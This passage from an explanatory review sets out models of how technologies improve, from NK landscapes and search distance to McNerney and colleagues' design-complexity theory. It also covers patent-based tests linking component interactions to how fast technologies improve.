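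Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) state the result more strongly, writing that local adaptation is bound to drive firms to the closest local peak. In the example, this is true of greedy firms but not of firms that accept any helpful change. A firm at 100 is one change from 000 and two from 111, but if it chooses at random among its three helpful changes, it reaches 111 two times out of three.

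Levinthal also found that when the environment changes, tightly coupled firms, whose features interact strongly, often fail. Those that survive have usually made a successful "reorientation", a change of many features at once. Reorientation matters less to the survival of loosely coupled firms, because they can adapt one feature at a time.

The example shows why. Suppose a firm is at 000 and a shift in demand lowers the contribution of component 1 there from 0.9 to 0.5. The firm's total falls from 2.0 to 1.6, but the best design one change away is worth only 1.3. The firm is worse off, and still no single change would help, although 111 would give it 2.5. If the components did not interact, the firm could look for a better setting of component 1 and leave the others alone.

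### How far from the present design to search

In Levinthal's firms, as in most adaptive walks, a trial usually changes one component. In *Optimal search on a technology landscape*, Kauffman, Lobo and Macready (2000) asked how many components a firm should change in each trial. They treated a design as a production recipe, a list of operations with a setting for each, and measured its performance by output per worker. They also set out the model in a US patent application, *Method for optimal search on a technology landscape* (Kauffman, Lobo and MacReady, 2001).

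In their simulations, a recipe had 100 operations with two settings each. They started from recipes with a performance of about 0.35, 0.5 or 0.7 and sampled 5,000 others at each distance, from one changed setting to all 100. They then estimated how much a firm would gain from the best of six trials at each distance.

When operations barely interacted, a firm that started at 0.5 did best by changing about 50 of them at once. When each operation interacted with about five others, the best number of changes was about 5, and with 11 others it was smaller still. Firms that started at 0.35 did best by trying recipes far from their present one, while those that started at 0.7 did best by staying close to it.

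A simplified version of the model shows why. Measure performance in standard deviations above or below the average of all designs, and let ρ be the correlation between neighbours. If the present design has performance θ, designs d changes away are normally distributed with

mean = θρ^d and variance = 1 − ρ^(2d).

A trial that changes more components has a wider range of possible results, but it also loses more of the present design's advantage. The wider range is better for an average design, which has no advantage to lose, but a good design can lose a lot. The table compares average and good designs when ρ is 0.9, with gains in standard deviations and failed trials counted as zero.

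| Components changed | Expected gain, average design | Chance of success, design 2 standard deviations above average | Expected gain, design 2 standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 32% | 0.092 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 8% | 0.035 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 2% | 0.009 |

The average design has a 50% chance of improvement at every distance.

Larger changes usually cost more to test. If each changed component costs the equivalent of 0.01 standard deviations and the firm considers only its next trial, the best number of changes is seven or eight for the average design and one for the good design. Kauffman and colleagues used a more general rule from search theory. For each distance, the firm calculates its reservation price, the present performance above which a trial at that distance is not worth its cost. The firm searches at the distance with the highest reservation price and stops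 when its present design's performance exceeds all of them.

Returns therefore diminish even without Muth's assumption that every trial is an independent draw from the same pool. Lobo and Macready (1999), in *Landscapes*, also used search distance to distinguish innovations, which are successful trials far from the present design, from minor improvements, which are successful trials nearby.

Kauffman and colleagues illustrate the sequence with early bicycles. Builders tried a large front wheel with a small back wheel, and the reverse, before they turned to details. Kauffman and colleagues also cite Freeman Dyson's estimate that people flew thousands of aircraft designs in the 1920s and 1930s, but modern aircraft descend from only a few hundred. These histories fit the model but do not test it, because variety could also shrink when customers, suppliers and repair shops settle on one type.

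Another weakness of the simplified version is that it lets a firm draw one-change trials indefinitely, because it describes the designs at each distance by an average and a spread. A real firm with 100 two-way choices has only 100 such trials. If none of them helps, the firm is at a local peak, and the formula's 32% chance of success no longer applies. Kauffman and colleagues also warn that the approximation can be poor when there are few interactions.

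### Why stuck firms might keep innovating

On a rugged landscape, local search soon reaches a peak and stops. Lobo, Miller and Fontana (2004), in *Neutrality in Technological Landscapes*, objected that real firms do not stop this way. They cited the economist William Baumol's observation that firms in market economies innovate routinely, and many studies finding that firms search mostly near what they already know. If both are true, local search cannot get stuck as easily as the model implies.

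They addressed this by letting firms accept changes that leave performance the same. Biologists had found that many genetic mutations have no noticeable effect and a series of them can lead far across a landscape without any loss of fitness. Such a path is called a neutral network. An organism or firm that drifts along it may reach a point where one more change helps, although the same change would have been harmful or useless at the start.

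This could free the bicycle builder who was stuck with rim brakes. The frame, fork and wheels that disc brakes need each add a little weight. If each difference is too small to notice, the builder may adopt the new frame one year, the fork the next and the wheels after that, without the bicycle ever seeming worse. The builder can then switch to disc brakes with one more change.

Lobo and colleagues give several reasons why designs might count as equal. Tests have limited precision, and different technologies can do the same job about equally well. In the late 1950s, for instance, airlines were flying the propeller-driven DC-7, the turboprop Electra and the jet-powered Caravelle. Programmers also deliberately switch between equal designs when they refactor software, which means rewriting the code to make new features easier to add without changing what the program does.

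To test the idea, they simulated firms with 100 components, each with three possible settings. They divided the performance scale into 10, 15, 20 or 25 equal bands and treated all designs within a band as equally good. Firms accepted any change that did not move them to a lower band. For each combination of band count and ruggedness, they ran 1,000 searches and compared them with ordinary adaptive walks.

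The results gave the remedy only limited support. On smooth and moderately rugged landscapes, firms that accepted equal changes improved more slowly than ordinary local searchers and tended to end lower. They did better only on the most rugged landscape, where the correlation between neighbours was 0.2. With 100 components, that correlation means K = 79, so each component depends on 79 of the 99 others. Few real products are likely to be so interconnected. Lobo and colleagues expected larger benefits in models that build connected neutral paths directly, because high ruggedness in their own model may break up the paths.

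Firms might also escape local peaks by looking further ahead. Hovhannisian objected that firms in the NK model search like someone who has never heard of chess, moving a random piece without considering the next move. In his alternative, firms still change one component at a time, but they compare several options, look several changes ahead, and may accept a temporary loss on the way to a better design. A firm at 000 in the three-component example would find 111 by looking three changes ahead and evaluating all seven other designs. With 100 components, 166,750 other designs are within three changes, so looking ahead helps only if the firm can evaluate most of them cheaply or knows which to ignore.

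Finally, the landscape may change. Kauffman and Levin describe an idea of the geneticist John Gillespie, who assumed that a change in the environment slightly reorders the ranking of designs. A design that was a local peak may then be only third or fourth best among its neighbours, so a few improvements become possible before the search stops again. Firms whose markets keep changing would innovate in bursts even if they only searched locally. But some of those innovations would only restore performance lost to the change, so the idea explains continual innovation better than it explains costs that fall for decades.

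## How component interactions set the rate of improvement, 1998 to 2011

Local search in the NK model soon stops at a peak, but on many real performance curves costs fall for decades. In 1998 Kauffman and three co-authors put interacting components into a model of factory costs, and some of their simulations produced such curves. McNerney and colleagues later simplified this model enough to derive the improvement exponent. They found that it depends on how many components each change affects, not on how many the product has.

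### Production recipes

Economists have traditionally described a firm's technology by production plans, which list quantities of inputs and outputs. A plan might state that ten hours of labour and two kilograms of steel tubing make one bicycle frame. In *The production recipes approach to modeling technological innovation*, Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues (2000; working paper 1998) added a recipe to the plan, which is a complete description of the engineering process that turns the tubing into a frame. They also included recipes that nobody has discovered yet, whereas standard theory covers only existing ones.

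In this model the components are the steps of a recipe. A trial changes how the factory carries out a step, which changes the cost of that step and any steps linked to it. For example, switching from brazing frames to welding them changes the cost of joining the tubes. It also changes the cost of painting, because workers no longer have to clean off the residue that brazing leaves. The new recipe is worth keeping only if the total cost falls.

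The model has six parameters. Two of them, the number of steps and how much the steps interact, describe the recipe. The other four are the number of ways to carry out each step, how far from the present recipe the factory searches, how many units it makes per trial, and how long the production run lasts.

These settings can change the shape of the curve. Suppose a recipe has 20 steps that do not interact, and each can be done in ten ways. The factory could find the best recipe in 180 trials, and its costs would then stay flat. But if it ran one trial per unit and stopped after 100 units, its performance curve would end before the flat part.

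Auerswald and colleagues simulated the model with different parameter values and found that, with the right values, its curves matched observed ones. McNerney and colleagues describe the simulated curves as looking like power laws under some circumstances. This is fairly weak support for the model, because a model with six adjustable parameters can fit many curves. Simulations also do not explain why a curve is a power law or predict the exponent for a product that nobody has simulated.

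### A trial in four steps

McNerney and colleagues simplified the model by fixing four of its parameters. In their version, production never ends, the factory makes one trial per unit, each trial starts with a change to a single component, and there is no limit to the ways to implement a component. Their example of a component is the step "move a box across a room", which a factory might implement with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt.

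The cost of a design is the sum of the costs of its components. The model would work equally well for any other measure that adds up across components, such as an airplane's weight, but not for one that doesn't, such as its top speed.

A design structure matrix is a table that records the interactions between components, with one row and one column for each component. A mark in row i and column j means that changing component j affects component i. Every component affects its own cost, so the diagonal is always full. Engineers already used these tables to manage complicated projects, and McNerney and colleagues reproduce one for a car's brake system with 13 components.

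A trial then has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Use the matrix to find all the components that a change to it affects. These form its cluster, and their number is its connectivity d.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. Adopt all the new costs if their sum is lower than the cluster's present cost. Otherwise keep all the old ones.

Suppose that changing a bicycle's brakes affects the cost of only the brakes and the wheels, which start at $40 and $60. If a trial gives brakes for $55 and wheels for $30, the builder adopts both, because the total falls from $100 to $85. If the next trial gives brakes for $10 and wheels for $80, the builder rejects both, because the total would rise to $90, even though the brakes would be $45 cheaper.

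Within the cluster, the builder must accept or reject each draw as a whole, like Muth's searcher. But a trial no longer affects every part of the bicycle, since the frame, fork, tyres and gears keep their present costs.

### Why linked components are harder to improve

The chance that a trial succeeds falls steeply as connectivity rises. It is easiest to work out when all new costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the component difficulty γ is 1.

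If a change affects only one component that costs C, a new draw is cheaper with probability C. If a change affects two components with a combined cost of C, the two new costs are a random point in a square with sides of length 1. The new draw is cheaper if the point lands in the corner where the two costs add up to less than C, which is a triangle with an area of C²/2.

With three components, the point lies in a cube, and the successful corner is a pyramid with a volume of C³/6. For d components the same reasoning gives

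chance of success = C^d / d!

where d! is 1 × 2 × 3 × … × d. Mathematicians call the corner a simplex and the box a hypercube, and the chance of success is the volume of one divided by the volume of the other. The formula holds when C is at most 1.

The table shows the result for clusters in which every component costs the same.

| Connectivity d | Chance of success, components cost 0.1 each | Chance of success, components cost 0.05 each | Average cut in the cluster's cost after a success |
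|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.45% | 0.056% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.11% | 0.0067% | 20% |

When each component costs 0.1, a builder needs an average of 10 trials to improve a component that affects only itself, but about 940 to improve one that affects four. The second takes more trials because the four new costs must add up to less than the four old ones.

The gap also widens as the product improves. If γ is 1, halving the component costs makes success half as likely when d is 1 and one-sixteenth as likely when d is 4. In general, halving the costs divides the chance of success by 2^(γd), because each of the d draws must fall in a range that is 2^γ times less likely.

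### From single trials to a power law

The average saving per trial is the chance of success multiplied by the average saving when a trial does succeed. If the design costs c and all its components have the same connectivity, the chance of success is proportional to c^(γd). A success cuts the cluster's cost by a fixed percentage on average, so the saving in money is proportional to c. Multiplying the two gives

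dc/dt ∝ −c^(γd+1),

where t is the number of trials.

In the table's example, γ is 1 and d is 2. Two components that cost 0.1 each have a 2% chance of improving, and a success saves a third of their combined cost of 0.2, so the average saving is 0.0013 per trial. At half the cost, the chance is 0.5% and a success saves a third of 0.1, for an average of 0.00017. Halving the cost therefore cuts the average saving per trial to one-eighth, or 1/2^(γd+1).

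To solve the equation, consider 1/c^(γd) instead of c. By the chain rule, this quantity grows by the same amount with every trial. After many trials it is therefore proportional to t, which means

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd)), or α = 1/(γd).

Halving the cost takes 2^(γd) times as many trials. If γ is 1, the progress ratio is 50% for a connectivity d of 1, 71% for 2, and 79% for 3, which is close to Wright's 80%.

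A cluster of d components, each with difficulty γ, thus behaves like one of Muth's pools with difficulty γ × d. To get Wright's curve, Muth needed a pool in which halving the cost makes success one-eighth as likely, but had no independent reason to expect one. McNerney and colleagues can start from the simplest pool, where γ is 1, and get the same curve if each change affects three components. For a technology whose cost falls by only 5% per doubling, each change would have to affect 13 or 14 components.

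They tested the formula by simulating designs with 10 and 30 components and a connectivity of 1 or 4. In the long run, the simulated costs followed power laws with the predicted exponents, but the formula for the level of cost consistently gave values that were somewhat too high.

The theory also correctly predicted a slow start, but it underestimated how slow the start would be when connectivity was high. One reason is that its formula for the chance of success fails at high costs. For four components that each cost the maximum of 1, the formula gives a probability of more than 1,000%, so the theory predicts much faster early progress than is possible.

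### Why the number of components does not matter in the long run

The number of components n determines only how often a trial picks a given component. This affects every stage of the search equally, so n does not appear in the exponent.

Suppose all components are independent, γ is 1 and every component starts at its highest possible cost. A product with 10 components needs about 100 trials to cut its cost to a tenth and about 1,000 to cut it to a hundredth. A product with 1,000 components needs about 10,000 and 100,000. The larger product needs more trials to reach the same proportional reduction, but both need ten times as many trials in total for the next tenfold reduction.

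In practice the delay may matter more than the exponent. A firm that can run only 1,000 trials would improve the small product a great deal but would barely improve the large one, where each component would have been tried only once on average. Large products therefore still take more trials to improve than small ones, but size alone cannot explain why one performance curve is steeper than another after a long search.

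### Bottlenecks

In real products, some changes affect many components and others affect few. A component's cost can fall in a trial that starts with a change to that component or to any other component that affects it. In the long run, whichever of these changes affects the fewest components determines how fast the component improves, because it is the easiest way to lower the component's cost.

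The whole product then improves only as fast as its slowest component. Components that improve quickly soon cost almost nothing, so the slow ones account for nearly all the remaining cost. McNerney and colleagues therefore define design complexity d* in two stages. For each component, find the smallest connectivity among the components that can change its cost. The largest of these numbers is d*, and

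α = 1/(γd*).

Consider a product with four components. Changing A affects only A, changing B affects A and B, changing C affects A, B and C, and changing D affects all four. Its design structure matrix looks like this:

| Component affected | Change A | Change B | Change C | Change D | Smallest connectivity in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| B | | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
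| C | | | yes | yes | 3 |
| D | | | | yes | 4 |
| **Connectivity** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | |

The only way to make D cheaper is to change D, which affects all four components. The design complexity is therefore 4. If γ is 1, the improvement exponent is 1/4 and the progress ratio is 84%.

Now suppose engineers redesign D so that changing it affects only two components, C and D. Both can then improve through changes to D, because changing D is now an easier way to lower C's cost than changing C itself. The design complexity falls to 2, the exponent rises to 1/2 and the progress ratio becomes 71%.

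If engineers instead redesign C so that changing it affects only C, they remove the same number of interactions, but the exponent stays at 1/4 because D is as hard to improve as before.

| | Original design | D affects only C and D | C affects only C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest route to A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Easiest route to B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Easiest route to C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Easiest route to D | 4 | 2 | 4 |
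| Design complexity d* | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Improvement exponent α, if γ = 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Suppose the original product and the one with the redesigned D both cost $100 after 1,000 trials and have reached their long-run rates of improvement. The original will cost $50 after 16,000 trials and $10 after 10 million. The redesigned product will cost $50 after 4,000 trials and $10 after 100,000.

McNerney and colleagues support the formula for d* with this kind of reasoning and with simulations, but they do not give a general proof. In the simulations, the formula correctly predicted the average long-run rate in every case they studied.

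The bottleneck may take a long time to dominate the cost. Suppose a product costs $100 after 1,000 trials, with $90 from components with an exponent of 1 and $10 from a bottleneck with an exponent of 1/4. After 16 times as many trials, the product costs about $10.60, a fall of 89%. The next sixteenfold increase cuts the cost by 73% and the one after that by 55%, because the bottleneck makes up more and more of what remains. The falls approach 50%, the rate for the bottleneck alone. An engineer who estimated the exponent from the early data would therefore be much too optimistic about later improvement. Onshore wind, with its falling turbine costs, is a similar case.

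### Steady progress and sudden steps

Progress is smoother when a design has several bottlenecks than when it has one. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs 50,000 times each. In one design, four components shared the largest value, 2, and individual cost curves stayed close to the average. In another, the slowest component had a value of 4 and the next slowest had 2, and the cost curves had long flat stretches and occasional large drops. The third design had two dominant components, and its cost curves were in between.

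In McNerney and colleagues' model, the single bottleneck improves slowly because trials that change it rarely succeed. They write that this is because it is "rarely chosen for improvement", but their rule gives every component the same chance of being picked in each trial.

Several bottlenecks make progress smoother, as a simple case shows. If a cluster has no links to the rest of the product, its improvements are records, as in Muth's pool, and the next doubling of trials has a 50% chance of bringing no improvement. If the product has four such clusters, the chance that none of them improves is only about 6%. Their costs also partly average out, so one lucky or unlucky cluster has less effect on the total.

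Redesigning D in the four-component product should therefore make progress steadier as well as faster. D is the only bottleneck in the original design, but after the redesign B, C and D all have a value of 2.

When a single bottleneck component dominates, luck has a lasting effect. A lucky firm may find a much cheaper version of that component early. For a while, the other components make up more of the product's cost, and because they are easier to improve, the cost falls faster than the long-run rate. In the simulations, unlucky firms settled on the long-run slope quickly, while lucky firms took much longer in some designs. Two firms with the same product and the same number of trials could therefore have quite different performance curves.

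### Connectivity and Kauffman's K

Connectivity, d, is easy to confuse with the K in Kauffman's model. Connectivity is the number of components that changing one component affects, while K is the number of other components that one component's contribution depends on. In a design structure matrix, the number of marks in a component's column is its d, and the number in its row is its K + 1. The averages of d and K + 1 are equal because both count the same marks, but a single component's d and K + 1 can be very different.

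The original four-component product is an extreme example. A's cost depends on all three other components, so its K is 3, the highest possible. But A is the easiest component to improve, because changing it affects no other component. D's cost depends on no other component, so its K is 0, yet D is the bottleneck because changing it affects all the others. Progress slows in this model because changing one component can make others worse.

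The two models also differ in whether a long search can get stuck. In an NK landscape every design has a fixed value, so a searcher on a local peak gains nothing by trying the same single changes again. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, each trial draws new costs for the whole cluster. There is always some chance that these will be lower than the present costs, so the model has no local peaks, and improvement keeps slowing but never stops.

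The bicycle builder therefore wouldn't get stuck with rim brakes in this model. If changing the brakes affects the wheels, frame and fork, a trial gives all four parts new costs at once, as though the builder had adapted the other three to the new brakes. Most such trials fail, but the builder never has to make the bicycle worse before making it better.

The arrangement of interactions also matters less in this model than in an NK landscape, as long as every component has the same connectivity. An NK landscape with 12 components in four separate groups of three is much easier to search than one with 12 components and the same number of interactions placed at random. In this model, d* is 3 for both arrangements, so the exponent is the same.

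Interactions only do harm in this model, because each component draws its costs from the same pool whether or not it is linked to others. In Kauffman's model they can also be useful, since a moderate number of them raises the best peaks. Real engineers often link components for good reasons. For example, making the body of a car carry the load saves the weight of a separate frame, but then a change to the body affects much more of the car. Removing such a link may speed up later improvement but make the current product worse, an effect the model leaves out.

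### Applying the model to real products

Unlike earlier models, the formula predicts that products with a higher d* will improve more slowly. If engineers can draw a product's design structure matrix, they can compute d* without looking at the performance curve. Koen Frenken, an economist of innovation at Eindhoven University of Technology, told MIT News in 2011 that the paper "provides a long-awaited theory" of why learning rates differ so much between technologies.

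The main obstacle to testing the model is that component difficulty, γ, is hard to measure separately from d*. The performance curve gives only the product γd*, so a technology with a γ of 3 and a d* of 1 has the same exponent as one with a γ of 1 and a d* of 3. McNerney and colleagues therefore propose comparing many technologies and assuming that γ is constant or that its variations average out.

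Jessika Trancik, one of the model's four developers, suggested to MIT News that the method works best for comparing technologies with similar components but different design complexity, such as two approaches to new solar cells. If both technologies have the same γ, whatever its value, the one with twice the design complexity should have an exponent half as large.

The level of detail in the matrix is another difficulty. Engineers can list whole systems, such as a car's electrical and fuel systems, or individual parts. McNerney and colleagues warn that the two lists will generally give different values of d*.

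Suppose an engineer studying the four-component product treats A and B as one system and C and D as another. A change to the AB system affects only that system, and a change to the CD system affects both, so d* is 2. After the redesign of D, changing C still affects A and B, so the engineer's matrix does not change. The exponent has doubled from 1/4 to 1/2, but the engineer still finds a d* of 2 and would wrongly conclude that γ had fallen from 2 to 1.

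McNerney and colleagues also acknowledge that their matrix stays fixed, although many real improvements come from changing how components interact. They suggest another test, in which researchers with a series of matrices for one technology over time could check whether the exponent rises when d* falls. Frenken suggested a laboratory version that would measure how quickly people improve at solving problems of different complexity.

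Frenken also concluded that firms and governments should spend research money on simplifying existing technologies as well as on inventing new ones. The four-component example supports this only if the money goes to the right component, since simplifying C does not raise the long-run rate of improvement.

The model leaves out some features of real performance curves. A trial that would raise the total cost always fails, so costs can never rise, as they did for nuclear reactors and for the B-17 when Boeing cut production. The model also assumes that every component's cost can fall arbitrarily close to zero, whereas Muth's model allows for a lowest possible cost.

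Finally, the trials are blind, as in Muth's model. The factory picks a component at random even when its engineers know which one is limiting improvement. McNerney and colleagues note that the model's predictions could change if new costs were drawn relative to the present design. Testing whether the simple formula is still a useful guide to real technologies requires data. Later studies, including *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, compared the interactions in real products with how fast those products improved.

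## Tests on patents and performance data, 2001 to 2021

McNerney and colleagues' formula predicts that a technology improves more slowly when its components interact more. Testing this requires a measure of interaction that works for products as different as aircraft, batteries and medical scanners. Researchers have mostly used patents, because they cover nearly every field over a long period.

### Interdependence and useful inventions

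In *Technology as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001), Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson used patents to test ideas from the NK model. The US patent office sorts inventions into thousands of subclasses, and most patents belong to several. Fleming and Sorenson treated these subclasses as the components of an invention. They assumed that a component is easy to combine, and so interacts little, if inventors have already used it with many different partners. For each subclass they calculated

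ease of combination = number of other subclasses it has appeared with / number of earlier patents in it,

and for each patent

interdependence = number of its subclasses / sum of their ease scores.

Suppose 100 earlier patents involve bicycle lamps and together fall into 80 other subclasses, while 100 involve hub gears and together fall into only 20 others. Lamps score 80/100, or 0.8, and hub gears score 0.2. A patent that combines the two has an interdependence of 2/(0.8 + 0.2), or 2. Its interdependence would be 1.25 if both components scored 0.8, and 5 if both scored 0.2.

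They used the number of times later patents cited each invention as a sign of how useful other inventors found it. Usefulness followed an inverted U, highest for patents with moderate interdependence and lower for those with low or high interdependence.

This agrees with the NK model, where local peaks are highest when each component depends on a few others. But the agreement is loose, because interdependence calculated from patents is not on the same scale as Kauffman's K, so nobody can check whether the two curves peak at the same level of interdependence.

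The result also doesn't show how fast technologies improve. Citations to a single patent measure how good one invention was, and a technology with strongly interacting parts might produce good inventions very rarely. *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, an account of this research for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, similarly describes designs with independent parts as giving predictable but small improvements, and tightly coupled designs as riskier and more likely to produce breakthroughs. In its example, Apollo's customized computer workstations outperformed Sun's, which used standard parts, for years. Apollo then had trouble keeping up its pace of innovation, and Sun eventually overtook it. One pair of companies is weak evidence, but the case fits the idea that interaction between parts can help a product at first and slow its improvement later.

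A patent's value also doesn't rise in proportion to its citations. MIT Sloan Management Review mentions research in which a patent with 14 citations was worth 100 times as much as one with eight. If so, a few highly cited patents could make strongly coupled technologies more valuable overall, even if their patents receive fewer citations on average.

Critics have mostly objected to the measure of interdependence. Broekel (2019), in *Using structural diversity to measure the complexity of technologies*, points out that a combination may be rare because nobody would buy the result. Few inventors have put lamps in hub gears, for example, but that doesn't mean it would be hard. Hsieh (2010), in *Explicitly searching for useful inventions*, objects that the measure ignores how the chance of combining two kinds of component changes with tastes and science.

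Hsieh instead used citation networks to estimate how closely an invention's features were related. In US patents from 1975 to 1999, the most useful inventions again combined moderately related features. The inverted U is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one formula, although both studies depend on citations. Hsieh also predicted that if inventors kept working with the same set of features, their inventions would become less and less useful, which is close to what Muth's model implies for a fixed pool. The results for this prediction were inconclusive when Hsieh analyzed each type of industry separately.

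Other patent tests of the NK model had given mixed results, according to Ganco's *NK model as a representation of innovative search* (2017). Earlier researchers had tested selected predictions of the model. Ganco compared its full set of predictions with patent data and found that the fit was imperfect but better than previously thought.

### From growing ideas to yearly improvement

In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), MIT engineers Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee tried to explain why performance improves exponentially in so many technologies, and why the yearly rate varies from 3% to 65%.

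The model starts with a pool of ideas open to every technology. For example, guiding light through a fibre by reflecting it off the inside is useful in telecommunications, microscopes and fingerprinting. Inventors create new ideas by combining old ones. The Wright brothers learned from bicycles that a pilot would have to balance an airplane actively, and from birds that the wing tips could control its roll.

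In the simplest version of the model, each idea takes part in one attempted combination per time step, on average, so a pool of 100 ideas allows 50 attempts. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, the pool grows by 12.5%. The next step starts with more ideas and allows more attempts, so growth is exponential.

The pool of ideas cannot grow forever from a fixed set of basic ideas if each new idea may use a basic idea only once. Ten basic ideas then allow at most 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, ideas in total, and the pool would stagnate as it approached that number. Each new basic idea roughly doubles the limit. New basic ideas come from science, which depends on instruments that technology provides. When Basnet and Magee simulated a pool with only five basic ideas and slow progress in science, it grew in bursts, at an average of 4% to 6% per step.

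The second part of the theory describes how much a technology gains from the pool. Basnet and Magee treat each idea as a trial in McNerney and colleagues' model, with a component difficulty γ of 1. If a typical change affects d components, performance is proportional to the number of ideas to the power 1/d. They then add a scaling factor A, which is the power that relates performance to some dimension of the product. The yearly rate of improvement is

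rate = A × K / d,

where K is the yearly growth rate of the idea pool and has nothing to do with Kauffman's K.

A blast furnace has a scaling factor of about 1. Its output depends on its volume and its cost mostly on its surface area, so output per dollar is roughly proportional to its width. Making a furnace 10% wider raises its output per dollar by about 10%. Computer chips have a factor of about 3, because shrinking a transistor makes it faster and also leaves room for more transistors. Making every feature 10% smaller raises computing power per unit of volume by 37%.

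The table shows how much performance improves each year if the idea pool grows by 12.5% a year.

| Components affected by a change, d | Scaling factor 1 | Scaling factor 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 6.1% |

Basnet and Magee consider 6 a reasonable maximum for d and think scaling factors can differ by a factor of 3 or 4. With these ranges, the fastest technology could improve about 18 to 24 times as fast as the slowest, close to the 22 times they observed. But they chose the ranges without systematic measurements, so the match is only a sign that the theory is possible.

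### How the theory relates to a power law in trials

In this theory, cost falls as a power law in the number of ideas, and it falls exponentially over time because the number of ideas grows exponentially. When d is 3 and the scaling factor is 1, the power law matches Wright's law with a progress ratio of 79%, so each doubling of the number of ideas reduces cost to 79% of its previous level. If the pool of ideas grows by 12.5% a year, cost halves about every 18 years. If inventors instead added the same number of ideas every year, each halving would take longer than the last.

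This is Sahal's explanation of Moore's law with ideas in place of production, except that Basnet and Magee assume a single growth rate for all technologies. A field can therefore keep improving exponentially even if its own patenting doesn't grow, because it uses ideas from the rest of the pool. Fields then differ in speed only because of d and the scaling factor.

The theory explains steady yearly progress only by assuming that inventors make more attempts as the pool grows. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that growth would otherwise be stifled, and they cite exponential increases in patents, research spending and engineering graduates to support this assumption.

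One step of the derivation is also questionable because it applies McNerney and colleagues' equation for performance to the number of ideas that a product has successfully absorbed. In the original model, when d is 1, doubling the number of trials doubles performance but adds less than one success on average. The final formula can still be right if each success improves the design by a percentage, as in the original model, rather than by a fixed amount.

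### Counting words in patents

The formula predicts that a technology's yearly rate of improvement is proportional to 1/d. Design structure matrices are the obvious way to measure d, but making them requires interviews with many engineers. In *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, Basnet and Magee (2016) report finding only one matrix for a technology whose rate of improvement was known, so they used the text of patents instead. They later published the study as *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*.

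They reasoned that inventors who run into interactions will describe them as problems in their patents. In a capacitor patent, for instance, the inventor explains that the case must be sealed to keep the liquid inside from leaking and damaging nearby parts. To find words that signal interactions, Basnet and an intern read 60 patents on batteries, capacitors, wind power, solar panels and CT scanners, and listed 30 candidates. Most were too rare. "Problem" was common, but 42% of the time it referred to something else, such as a scanner being slow. "Parasitic" nearly always signalled an interaction, but it never appeared in the patents of 12 fields.

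Six words were left: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". In the patents the researchers had read, "overcome" signalled an interaction 98% of the time and "fail" 72% of the time.

Basnet and Magee then counted these words in the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 technologies, using only the title, abstract, background and summary. They divided each count by the total number of words. Aircraft had the highest share of the six words, followed by electric power transmission and flywheels. CT scanners had the lowest, and superconductors and MRI scanners were near the bottom. Basnet and Magee left out genome sequencing because its patents contain so many chemical formulas that the count was meaningless.

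Technologies whose patents used the six words less often tended to improve faster. The correlation between the yearly rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was +0.56 (p = 0.002).

To check whether a few technologies produced the correlation, Basnet and Magee recalculated it in 20 random groups of 14 drawn from the 27. It was positive in every group, ranging from +0.41 to +0.81 with an average of +0.59, so it is unlikely to depend on one or two unusual cases. The test doesn't show that the correlation would hold for other technologies, because all the groups come from the same 27, and any two of them share about seven members on average. With only 27 technologies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly +0.2 to +0.8.

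### How much the word count proves

A correlation of +0.56 means that the word count accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. Basnet and Magee expected a medium correlation because their formula also contains the scaling factor, which they did not measure. They also attribute some of the unexplained variation to noise in the word counts, especially for technologies where the words are rare.

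The missing scaling factor could cause a more serious problem than noise, because technologies that interact little may also scale well. Chips probably do both. Some of the correlation would then be due to scaling, and the effect of interaction would be smaller than it looks. Basnet and Magee estimate that chips improve about seven times as fast as combustion engines and that scaling explains at least a factor of three, so interaction could explain at most a factor of about 2.3. They add that two technologies are not a proper test, and suggest measuring scaling in at least ten.

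The six words are also a loose proxy for d. They indicate that somebody met a difficulty, but not how many components it involved, and the study assumes that twice as many of these words means twice as much interaction. Patent lawyers in different fields may also use the words at different rates. Slow progress could itself make the words more common, because engineers who have struggled with the same fault for decades will describe ways to overcome it in many of their patents.

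Even a perfect count of interactions would test a simpler claim than the one McNerney and colleagues made. In their model, the long-run rate of improvement depends only on the bottleneck, which a word count cannot identify because it averages over the whole technology. The test also measures improvement per year, whereas their formula predicts improvement per trial. The two are interchangeable only if the number of trials grows equally fast in every field.

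The study supports the claim that technologies that improve slowly have more of the difficulties that interactions would cause, but it is only weak evidence that interactions cause the slow improvement. A causal test would need something like the laboratory experiment Frenken proposed, or a technology that engineers redesigned to reduce interactions.

### Why machines that carry power are harder to divide

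Physical constraints that engineers cannot easily change may also make parts interact more in some technologies than in others. Daniel Whitney, an engineer at MIT, compared designing computer chips with designing machines such as engines, which combine mechanical, electrical and sometimes optical parts. Chips process information using very little power, but these machines have to carry a lot of power, which ties their parts together, according to Basnet and Magee's summary.

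Two connected parts transfer the most power when their impedances match. Impedance is a part's opposition to whatever flows through it, like resistance in a simple circuit. For example, a source with a resistance of 100 ohms delivers the most power to a part that also has 100 ohms, and that part receives half the voltage. If an engineer replaces the part with one of 200 ohms, the new part receives two-thirds of the voltage and the power falls by 11%. The engineer may then have to redesign the source as well.

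Chip designers deliberately do the opposite. If the driven part has a resistance of a million ohms, doubling it changes the part's share of the voltage from 99.990% to 99.995%. This makes no practical difference, so an engineer can redesign one part without changing the other. The driven part receives only 0.04% as much power as a matched one would. That loss would make an electric motor useless, but a chip works as long as its high and low voltages can be told apart.

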